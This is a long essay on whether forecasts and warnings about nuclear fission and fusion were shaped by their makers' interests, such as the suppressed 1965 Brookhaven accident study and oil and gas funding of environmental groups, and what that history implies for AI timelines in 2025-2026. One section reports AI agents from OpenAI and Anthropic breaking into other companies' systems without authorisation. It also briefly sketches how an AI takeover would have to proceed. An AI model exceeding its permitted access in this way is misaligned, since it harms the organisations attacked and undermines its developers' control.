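Optimistic forecasts did not keep American fusion research well funded. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, argues that major outside events caused every large rise and fall in support, and that scientific achievements alone never produced a sustained increase. The budget grew during the energy crisis of the 1970s and shrank after it ended, even though the law at the time set a goal of a reactor by 2000.

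The clearest evidence that incentives affect forecasts comes from the years after 1996. Congress told the Department of Energy to stop working to a schedule and focus on the underlying science. The department's advisers then described a programme with no date for a demonstration plant, and magnetic and laser researchers later drew up a joint plan that also had no timetable. Dates became common again when private companies began raising money from investors who wanted to know when to expect a return.

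## Were warnings about nuclear power driven by interests?

AI risk advocates mostly issue warnings, so they resemble the people who warned about reactor accidents and radiation more than they resemble Lewis Strauss, who promised cheap electricity, or the people who promised fusion power by a certain date. The nuclear critics faced similar accusations. Officials called some of them irresponsible, and supporters of nuclear power still say that oil money paid for their campaigns. The critics accused the Atomic Energy Commission of hiding dangers to protect the industry. Historians can now read many of the private letters and meeting records from these disputes and check motives that people at the time could only guess at.

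### A regulator that also promoted

Congress gave the commission its double role in 1954. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, calls this a "statutory conflict of interest". He wrote the book as a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the old commission's regulatory work. He says the agency gave him full access to its records and left the conclusions to him. He criticises both the old commission and its opponents.

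The strongest evidence against the commission is its handling of accident studies. In the 1950s companies were reluctant to build reactors without government insurance. Before Congress voted on the insurance in 1957, the commission asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate the damage from a very bad accident. It gave their report, WASH-740, to Congress, which approved the insurance with little debate. In 1964, three years before the insurance law was due to expire, the commission asked Brookhaven for an update. Reactors had become much larger, and the scientists assumed that every safety system would fail.

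The table combines Walker's figures with those in Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

| | 1957 report | 1965 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of the reactor | 100 to 200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Deaths in the worst case | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Chance of a major accident, per reactor per year | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion (a guess) | At most 1 in 500, with 95% confidence |

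A consulting firm calculated the 1-in-500 figure from only 1,500 reactor-years of operation. If each reactor's yearly chance of a catastrophe had been 1 in 500, the chance of getting through those years without one would have been about 5%, so the firm could rule out a higher risk with 95% confidence. Its experts believed the true risk was lower, but they had too little data to say how much lower. The figure therefore doesn't mean that reactors had become more dangerous.

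The commission needed a frightening worst case to justify the insurance, but its staff feared that the coal industry and local protesters would quote the draft's numbers. Industry reviewers urged the commission not to publish them. One commissioner, John Palfrey, disagreed at first. He pointed out that the commission was considering reactors near cities while arguing that the companies couldn't bear the risk of an accident themselves.

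In a two-page letter, the commission told Congress that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 report had estimated, but gave no figures. Another commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to mention the study. David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a planned Californian reactor, asked for a copy, and Palfrey replied that no new report was "in existence or contemplated".

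In an article for *The Nation* in October 1965, Pesonen accused the commission of suppressing the update, and Walker's documents show that he was right. But the cover-up is poor evidence that a catastrophe was likely. The Brookhaven scientists had calculated what could happen if everything went wrong and had declined to estimate the odds. An opponent who quoted 45,000 deaths without mentioning this would also have misled the public.

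### John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin

The commission's next large dispute was with scientists whose work it funded. John Gofman ran a biomedical programme at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, and Arthur Tamplin led a group there. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from nuclear tests had killed some 375,000 infants. Tamplin rejected this, but estimated that fallout might have caused up to 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. The commission's head of biology and medicine welcomed the criticism of Sternglass and asked Tamplin to move his own estimates to a more technical journal, but Tamplin refused.

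That autumn Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. They calculated that if every American received the permitted average dose of 0.17 rads a year throughout life, the country would have 17,000 extra cancer cases a year. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth. Later they raised their estimate to 32,000 cases and demanded zero exposure.

Their critics replied that the whole population couldn't receive that dose, because the limits applied at a plant's boundary and most people lived much further away. One commissioner estimated that all the plants in operation, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case a year. Gofman and Tamplin had acknowledged that actual exposure was far below the limit, but the headlines reported the larger number.

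A manager at Livermore made Tamplin revise a conference paper, and in 1970 the laboratory transferred 11 of the 12 people on his staff. The commission blamed budget cuts, but Walker concludes that the transfers were retaliation, since Tamplin's programme suffered far more than others and lost priority only after he began to speak out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *John Gofman, 88; physicist warned about radiation risks*, Gofman and Tamplin both eventually lost their positions at the laboratory. Their warning harmed their careers, which is good evidence that they were sincere. But Gofman also called his critics liars and said that there was "not a shred of honesty" in any of the commission's officials, some of whom had themselves been arguing for stricter limits.

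In June 1971 the commission proposed that designers aim to keep exposure at a plant's boundary to about 5 millirem a year, roughly a twentieth of natural background radiation and a hundredth of the legal limit for an individual. This was a much larger cut than Gofman and Tamplin had first requested. The commission's regulatory staff had started work on stricter limits before the public dispute, and Congress's atomic energy committee had blocked an earlier version. By 1971 the commission's own interests favoured stricter rules as well as lenient ones, because it wanted to recover its credibility and to act before the new Environmental Protection Agency did.

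Congress passed a law in 1974 that ended the double role. Early the next year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development. Separating the two jobs made sense whether or not any official had acted in bad faith.

### Coal, oil and gas money

Coal companies had the most obvious commercial reason to frighten people about reactors. In 1959 coal producers, railways, the miners' union and others formed the National Coal Policy Conference, which campaigned against federal support for nuclear power. But in the spring of 1965, Walker reports, the coal lobby reached an unwritten understanding with the commission. The lobby would stop attacking nuclear power on safety, and the commission's representatives would stop attacking coal plants for polluting the air. The lobby's silence on safety after that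 came from this agreement, so it was not evidence that reactors were safe.

Supporters of nuclear power more often cite Robert O. Anderson, who ran the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Adams (2013), in *Robert O. Anderson*, says Anderson gave the conservationist David Brower $200,000 in 1970 to start Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that opposes nuclear power. Adams found this in F. William Engdahl's book about oil politics. Atomic Insights' *Smoking gun Robert Anderson* gives the same amount but dates the gift to 1969, while RPMA Networks' *Founded for oil money by a nuclear opponent* puts it at $80,000. All these sources are hostile. Anderson probably did give Brower money, but the amount and date need a better source, such as the group's early financial records.

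The opposition to nuclear power seems to have come before Anderson's money. FoundSF's *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* describes a long quarrel within the Sierra Club, a conservation group, over a planned nuclear plant in California. The dissenters left in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth. Anderson may have funded Brower because of Brower's views on nuclear power, and the money may have helped him reach more people, but it can't have been the source of views he already held.

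Friends of the Earth was also an odd group to fund for someone who wanted to protect oil. Soon after it formed, it won a court order that blocked a plan to bury the Alaska oil pipeline in a trench, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Friends of the Earth* (1994). The pipeline companies had to build it above ground. Anderson may still have had a commercial motive for his gift, but the lawsuit makes it hard to argue that he controlled the group.

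The Sierra Club's gas money is much better documented because the club has confirmed it. Its executive director wrote in *Clean Energy* that the club had received more than $26 million since 2007 from individuals or subsidiaries of Chesapeake Energy, a large natural gas company. Walsh (2012) reported in TIME that most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, and helped pay for a campaign against coal. The club ended the arrangement in 2010 and says it gave up another $30 million in promised donations.

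The donations were a serious conflict of interest, since power companies that close coal plants may burn gas instead. But the conflict is mainly relevant to what the club said about coal and gas. The donations began almost 40 years after the quarrel over Diablo Canyon, so they can't explain why environmentalists first opposed nuclear power. They could have made the club slower to criticise gas drilling, a possibility TIME raised.

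### Did oil money create the radiation model?

A more ambitious accusation concerns the science behind radiation limits. Under the linear no-threshold model, each additional unit of radiation adds the same risk, even at very low doses, so no dose is completely safe. A genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended this model in June 1956. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese has attacked the research behind it in many articles since 2009. According to the paper *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*, Calabrese accuses several geneticists, above all the Nobel laureate Hermann Muller, of deliberately misrepresenting their data.

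Critics of the model also allege a financial motive. The Rockefeller Foundation, whose founder had made his fortune from Standard Oil, paid for the academy's work. Its grants came to $275,000, according to *A message to Fukushima*. *The 10th anniversary of the publication of genes and environment* adds that Warren Weaver, a foundation officer, chaired the panel, and that 13 of its 17 members were geneticists. *Low-dose radiation from A-bombs elongated lifespan and reduced cancer mortality* goes furthest, alleging that the oil industry "took over" the academy. The three articles share some of their wording, so they don't count as three independent findings.

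Nobody disputes that a foundation built on oil money had a role in the panel, but its motive is a guess. The most strongly worded of the three articles says only that the oil industry "might well have felt threatened" by atomic energy. A letter in which Weaver or a trustee asked for a particular conclusion would be much better evidence, but the critics cite none.

The dates are also evidence against the accusation. Ray-Chaudhuri, who worked in Muller's laboratory, concluded from experiments on fruit flies that radiation had no safe threshold for causing mutations. He presented the result in 1939, before anyone had built a nuclear reactor and 15 years before the foundation started its project. Even the article that counts the geneticists says most members of the panel already believed that all doses were harmful, so they would probably have given the same answer to a sponsor with no interest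 in oil.

The critics have a better point when they say the panel's members hardly discussed that belief. *Of Epistemes and Insects* relates the geneticist James Crow's account of the main disagreement, which was about how to measure the total harm from mutations. Muller wanted to use the loss of evolutionary fitness, but many of his colleagues thought this was a misleading measure of human welfare, and the final report was a compromise. The members apparently did not argue about whether a threshold existed.

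### What studies of nuclear workers found

The panel relied heavily on research into inherited mutations, whereas most modern studies of low doses look at cancer. These studies can test how well the model predicts cancer deaths, but they can't show whether Muller was honest about his data.

The largest recent study, INWORKS, followed 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rate of death from solid cancers rose by 52% for each gray of radiation (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). A gray is 100 rads, far more than most workers receive in a career. A straight line fitted the data reasonably well. Among doses below a tenth of a gray, the estimated increase per gray was about twice as large, though less certain. If there were a safe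 threshold within that range, the increase per gray would tend to be smaller there.

Smoking could have distorted the result if workers with higher doses also smoked more. The researchers didn't have complete smoking histories, so they repeated the analysis without lung cancer, and the result changed only modestly. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* page describes the findings as comparable to those for Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their doses almost instantly.

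National studies are less consistent. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, examined 167,003 British workers and found an increase of 28% per sievert, which is about the same as a gray for this kind of radiation. Laurent, Samson and colleagues (2022), in *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014*, reported a solid cancer result that was not statistically significant but was imprecise enough to be compatible with the others. INWORKS includes many of the same workers, so these studies are not independent checks on it. None of them can rule out a threshold at a very small dose, where any extra deaths would be too few to detect.

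The INWORKS estimate also allows a rough check of Gofman and Tamplin's number. Someone who received 0.17 rads a year would accumulate about 0.1 gray by age 60. At 52% per gray, that would raise their rate of death from solid cancers by about 5% after the ten-year delay that the study assumed. In a country with 300,000 such deaths a year, this would mean roughly 16,000 more, or about half as many at the British rate. The calculation is crude because it applies a result for adult workers to everyone, and Gofman and Tamplin were counting cases, not deaths. But it suggests that their estimate of the harm per unit of radiation was reasonable, though their critics were right that almost nobody would receive the dose.

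### How often was the interest real?

In all of these cases the accusers could point to a real financial or institutional connection, though the details of Anderson's gift are in some doubt. Only the records of the commission and the coal lobby show that an interest changed what people said in public, and in both cases it led them to say less about a danger. The gas money may have had a similar effect on the Sierra Club. But these disputes became famous partly because someone found a suspicious connection, so they can't show how common such interests were among everyone who argued about nuclear power.

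Knowing who had an interest did not settle who was right. The commission hid an accident study, but it may still have been correct that a catastrophe was very unlikely. Gofman and Tamplin criticised the agency that paid them, but their best-known figure was for a dose the public was never going to receive. The genetics panel took money from an oil fortune, but the model it recommended has since fitted the cancer deaths of nuclear workers fairly well.

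## What do the nuclear and fusion records show about AI?

AI researchers have been predicting human-level machines for about as long as physicists have been predicting fusion power. Muehlhauser (2016) collected many of the early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future" and that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to about 1994. More recently, Geoffrey Hinton, who now warns about AI, predicted in 2016 that it would take over radiologists' work within about five years, but hospitals still employ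 radiologists.

Critics can build a serious argument on this record. Like fusion researchers, experts who needed continued funding predicted a transformative technology within their own careers and were wrong for decades. When someone with shares or a grant predicts a new date, listeners have reason to expect that it will be wrong too.

The early record is a little better than its reputation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained many other errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Most were too early, but the 42% may still turn out to be right. Open Philanthropy funded work on AI risk, so it had some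 reason to favor a history that made the early forecasts look better, but Muehlhauser quotes the original sources at length and agrees that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was excessive.

Bold forecasts may have helped AI research win funding, but they didn't protect it from cuts, and the same was true of fusion. The American government cancelled its funding for machine translation after an advisory report in 1966 found little progress, and in the 1970s Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

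### Is AI always twenty years away?

Some people suspect that researchers prefer to predict that AI is 15 to 25 years away, close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 95 forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. Fifteen forecasts that had already failed followed a similar pattern. They found little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

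Armstrong and Sotala both worked at institutes concerned with the dangers of AI, so their result was awkward for their own side. But part of it was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column as recording whether each person was an expert, when it recorded how that person had reached a date. Several people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong then re-sorted the forecasts, separating researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, from other AI researchers.

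| Who made the forecast | Share placing AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Share placing it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build AGI were the most likely to expect it within a career. Self-interest could explain that, but so could selection, because someone who expects AGI in 200 years will probably work on something else. Other AI researchers also needed grants, but they predicted AGI within that convenient period half as often. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

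The way people collected the forecasts made experts look more optimistic than they were. In an example from AI Impacts (2015), Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The dataset included Kurzweil's forecast but not Kapor's. AI Impacts also found that surveys put human-level AI about a decade later than voluntary public statements do. Takeda's list of fusion forecasts had the same weakness, since people with a date to announce are easier to find than people without one.

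One finding does support the comparison with fusion. Forecasts made before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times for AI, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. The expected arrival of AI therefore moved about a year later with each year that passed, roughly as it did for fusion.

### Altman and "too cheap to meter"

Sam Altman has applied Lewis Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" to AI. Jonathan Stark quoted him in May 2024 as hoping for a world where "intelligence is too cheap to meter", and some of Stark's readers on LinkedIn dismissed this as self-serving. Altman later wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the goal was "well within grasp". Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* that this goal is the ultimate purpose of OpenAI's gigawatt data centres.

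Altman has better evidence than Strauss had. He told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*), which would be a fall of more than 100,000-fold. When Strauss spoke, the United States had only just broken ground on its first full-scale civilian nuclear power station. But Altman was describing his own product, and a "unit of intelligence" has no standard definition. Customers can also pay more even as prices fall, if they use AI for longer and harder tasks.

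Altman's own plans don't fit the phrase "too cheap to meter" very well. He expects the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity, which utilities still meter. In March 2026 he acknowledged that the phrase "didn't quite work" for energy. At the same event, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman says intelligence will be a utility*, he described a future in which people buy intelligence "from us on a meter". He probably means that AI will be very cheap, which is a much safer prediction than Strauss's.

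### Is general AI further away than fusion?

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI risk advocates, points out that physicists understand the laws behind fusion, agree that they have a workable blueprint, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. When the post appeared, nobody agreed on the rules underlying AGI, the author thought existing designs would fail at any size, and the largest projects cost tens of millions.

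Readers objected that funding mostly reflects politics, and that the author had misdescribed what experts in both fields believe. One pointed out that well-understood projects often never happen. Hitler's planned giant railway across Europe needed no new technology but was never built, whereas smartphones came as a surprise.

The premise about money no longer holds, since by June 2026 Anthropic alone had raised more than six times ITER's estimated cost. The premise about theory still holds, because developers have no equation that predicts what a larger model will be able to do. But engineers don't always need a theory first, and they built useful steam engines long before physicists understood heat.

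The blog post *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* argues that AI developers are postponing their hardest problems, such as the tendency of models to invent facts, as fusion researchers did. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz recalled asking a colleague, Marshall Rosenbluth, how fusion researchers would deal with a second set of instabilities in the plasma. Rosenbluth replied that they would deal with them after they had solved the first set. Modest success took about six decades. The post's warning is sensible, but it also claimed in early 2025 that larger models had stopped improving much, and evidence from the next 18 months counted against that claim.

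### The analogy point by point

The table compares AI with fission when utilities were rushing to order reactors, and with fusion throughout its history.

| | Fission in the 1960s | Fusion | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the product in use? | Yes, in a few small plants | No | Yes, by hundreds of millions of people |
| How do people measure progress? | Cost per kilowatt | Triple product and energy gain | Test scores, length of tasks, revenue |
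| Did the money arrive? | Yes | Much less than American planners wanted | Yes |
| Is the goal defined? | Yes, power cheaper than coal's | Yes, affordable net electricity | No agreed definition |
| What separates a good test from practical value? | Construction costs | Efficiency, materials and tritium supply | Reliability on long, untidy tasks |

The first row weakens the comparison with fusion the most. A fusion plant that produces slightly less energy than it uses has nothing to sell, but an AI model that makes mistakes can still be worth paying for, so AI companies don't have to rely on promises alone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion by April 2026.

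Revenue is weaker evidence about the future. Reactor orders surged in the 1960s after manufacturers set prices that lost them money. If AI companies also charge less than their services cost to provide, today's sales overstate how much customers would buy at full price. Even a very profitable programming tool wouldn't prove that superintelligence was close.

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. The horizon has grown quickly, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts based on it have "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows how long a horizon a model would need to replace programmers, or whether any length would be enough. They have also started using revenue and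 the speed-up that programmers get from AI.

Naam compares forecasts based on these tests with data about how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts predict. He blames this partly on the tests, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. The National Ignition Facility has a similar gap between its energy gain measured against the laser energy reaching the fuel target and its gain measured against the electricity the facility uses. But fusion's gap has prevented any sale of electricity, while AI's gap only reduces how much work it can do without help.

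Dean could argue that fusion was late because Congress never paid for the plan. AI companies have had enormous sums to spend, so if progress stalls now, they will find it hard to blame a lack of funds.

AI compares worst with nuclear power and fusion on how clearly its goal is defined. Donovan's complaint that nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence still holds, and AGI is only slightly clearer. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* in October 2026 with "AGI 2027" and didn't define the term. Benaich grades his own forecasts, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, but he will struggle to grade this one. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of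 non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Part of the 23-year gap between the two forecasts probably comes from different definitions.

### How forecasts moved in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* interprets this as a median of about 2070. In 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms its own development in 2027. By the start of 2026 he had become more cautious and gave a 50% chance that AI would replace a leading company's programmers by late 2029. In April he moved that date to mid-2028, partly because models were improving faster on METR's tests.

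The largest change came on 10 November, after METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that 2027 was now the likely date for a system good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers, unless people deliberately slowed down. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

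Demis Hassabis has also brought his forecast forward. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, but during 2026 he changed his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also said that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to discount his tone. His date is harder to dismiss, because he presumably wanted governments' attention in 2025 too, when he gave a later one.

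Others read the evidence differently. Naam says that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that a system fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. But he reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take control within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

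Naam and the *AI 2027* group are partly describing different companies. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, while METR's estimate concerns Anthropic. Both could be right if Anthropic is ahead, or if faster research doesn't immediately produce models that can handle ordinary work. Anthropic could help settle the disagreement by publishing the same kind of data as OpenAI.

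Unlike forecasts of fusion, most recent forecasts of AI have underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had a reputation to defend, but he judged his own forecasts too slow as well. Eighteen months is a short record, and people who predict the next year of test scores well can still be wrong about AGI.

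### A late technology can still be dangerous

A missed deadline is much stronger evidence against a predicted date than against a warning about what the technology would do once it arrived. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that fusion is easy and has existed for about 70 years in bombs, and that only controlled fusion has proved hard. Someone who had dismissed the hydrogen bomb because fusion power was always late would have made a serious mistake. AI could resemble fusion in this way if powerful systems turned out to be easier to build than controllable ones.

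Dates still matter for deciding what to do. If superintelligence is 50 years away, researchers have time to study how to control it, and a pause today would give up benefits for little gain in safety, but if it could arrive next year, waiting for better evidence is risky. Forecasters who keep missing their dates have also shown that they understand the technology less well than they thought, so people should be slightly less confident in their other claims about it.

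People who took AI seriously early have been right at least about its importance. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, admits he once thought several of them were making a bad bet with their careers. But he doesn't say he should have adopted their exact view of the dangers, and AI's success as a product doesn't confirm that view. Warnings about future systems also share the weakness O'Sullivan saw in promises, because nobody can hold the speaker to account until the system exists. Warnings are easier to judge when they predict something current systems might already do.

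### AI agents that broke into other companies

For years, AI risk advocates had warned that a capable system might pursue a task in ways its developer hadn't intended and ignore limits on its access. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and the break-ins by Claude models fit that warning.

A reader can assess these events without deciding whether Altman or Amodei is honest. The break-ins targeted other organisations, and people who disagree about nearly everything else accept that they happened. Some blame poor security or badly configured tests, while others think the agents had learned to pursue goals their developers didn't want.

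Carelessness would be less alarming than a model with bad goals, but not very reassuring. A developer that can't keep today's agents inside a test will have more trouble with stronger ones, and two leading companies failed at this in the same year. On either explanation, the agents went beyond producing alarming text and gained access to real computers without authorisation.

Extinction would require much more than breaking into a computer company. An AI system would need to keep control of enough computing power to survive, defeat the people trying to stop it, including governments, and have both the means and some reason to kill or permanently disempower humanity.

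A listener should therefore become moderately more worried. Suppose break-ins like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if advanced AI will be very hard to control, and a 45% chance if it won't, because ordinary security failures are common. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who had put the chance of serious control problems at 10% should raise it to about 18%. The chance of extinction would be lower, since people might contain the problems.

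Years without an AI catastrophe wouldn't prove much about the risk of one. In 1965, reactors had not operated long enough to show that a catastrophe was very unlikely. Frontier AI's safety record is an even weaker basis for predicting future risk, because developers keep replacing the models.

### Choosing which past technologies to compare

Fusion is one possible comparison, and a different example from nuclear physics could support the opposite conclusion. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the chain reaction that makes it possible. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and a reactor was running in Chicago by the end of 1942. Rutherford had no product to protect and knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive. He was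 right about the methods known in 1933 but did not foresee that someone would think of a new one.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish forecasts that depend on steady work from those that depend on a new idea, and they think the first kind is much easier to make. Altman believes AI has mostly reached the stage of steady work, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that the "least-likely part of the work is behind us". Hassabis still lists unsolved problems, including memory and the ability to keep learning after training. If those need a new idea, it could come next month or in 30 years, and no one can tell which from a graph of past progress.

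Solar power beat its forecasts through steady work. Official projections repeatedly underestimated how fast it would grow and how cheap it would become. Factories make solar panels in huge numbers and learn from each batch, whereas builders made most American reactors to order, and costs rose. AI resembles both. Companies can copy a finished model almost for free and improve it within months, but they depend on enormous data centres, whose construction can run late.

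Considering only fusion, or only Rutherford and solar power, largely determines the answer. A fair comparison would include every technology that experts once called transformative, including those forgotten because they failed. Such a list would be hard to compile. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined old forecasts covering ten years or more and found that many were too vague to score. The history of technology is a better reason to widen the range of forecast dates for AI in both directions than to move the whole range later.

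### Did alarm stop nuclear power?

Supporters of faster AI development draw a different lesson from nuclear history. Marc Andreessen, one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, argued in 2023 that excessive caution had prevented the wide use of nuclear power and that society should not repeat the mistake. He has money in AI companies, but his argument deserves an answer on its merits. Where power companies burned coal instead of building reactors, the pollution killed people, few of whom knew that a decision about nuclear power had affected them. Delaying AI could lead to deaths in a similar way if it postponed new medicines.

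The argument is only partly right about the history. Public concern contributed to stricter rules, which raised costs, but weak demand and poor cost estimates also held nuclear power back. With less alarm, the United States would probably have built more reactors, but still far fewer than the Atomic Energy Commission forecast.

AI is in a stronger commercial position than nuclear power was in the 1970s. Demand is growing, and investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. Warnings have not cut off the industry's funding so far. A strict law still could, particularly for smaller companies and open-weight developers, so the details of a law matter more than how alarmed people are.

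Andreessen's comparison also depends on the two dangers being alike. The worst case in the Brookhaven draft of 1965 was 45,000 deaths from one reactor, a terrible accident but one the country could have recovered from. If AI risk advocates are right, the worst outcome of moving too fast is permanent, whereas people can end a pause whenever they decide it is needless. This difference favours caution only if the danger is likely enough to justify the losses from a pause, and nobody can work out that likelihood from the history of reactors.
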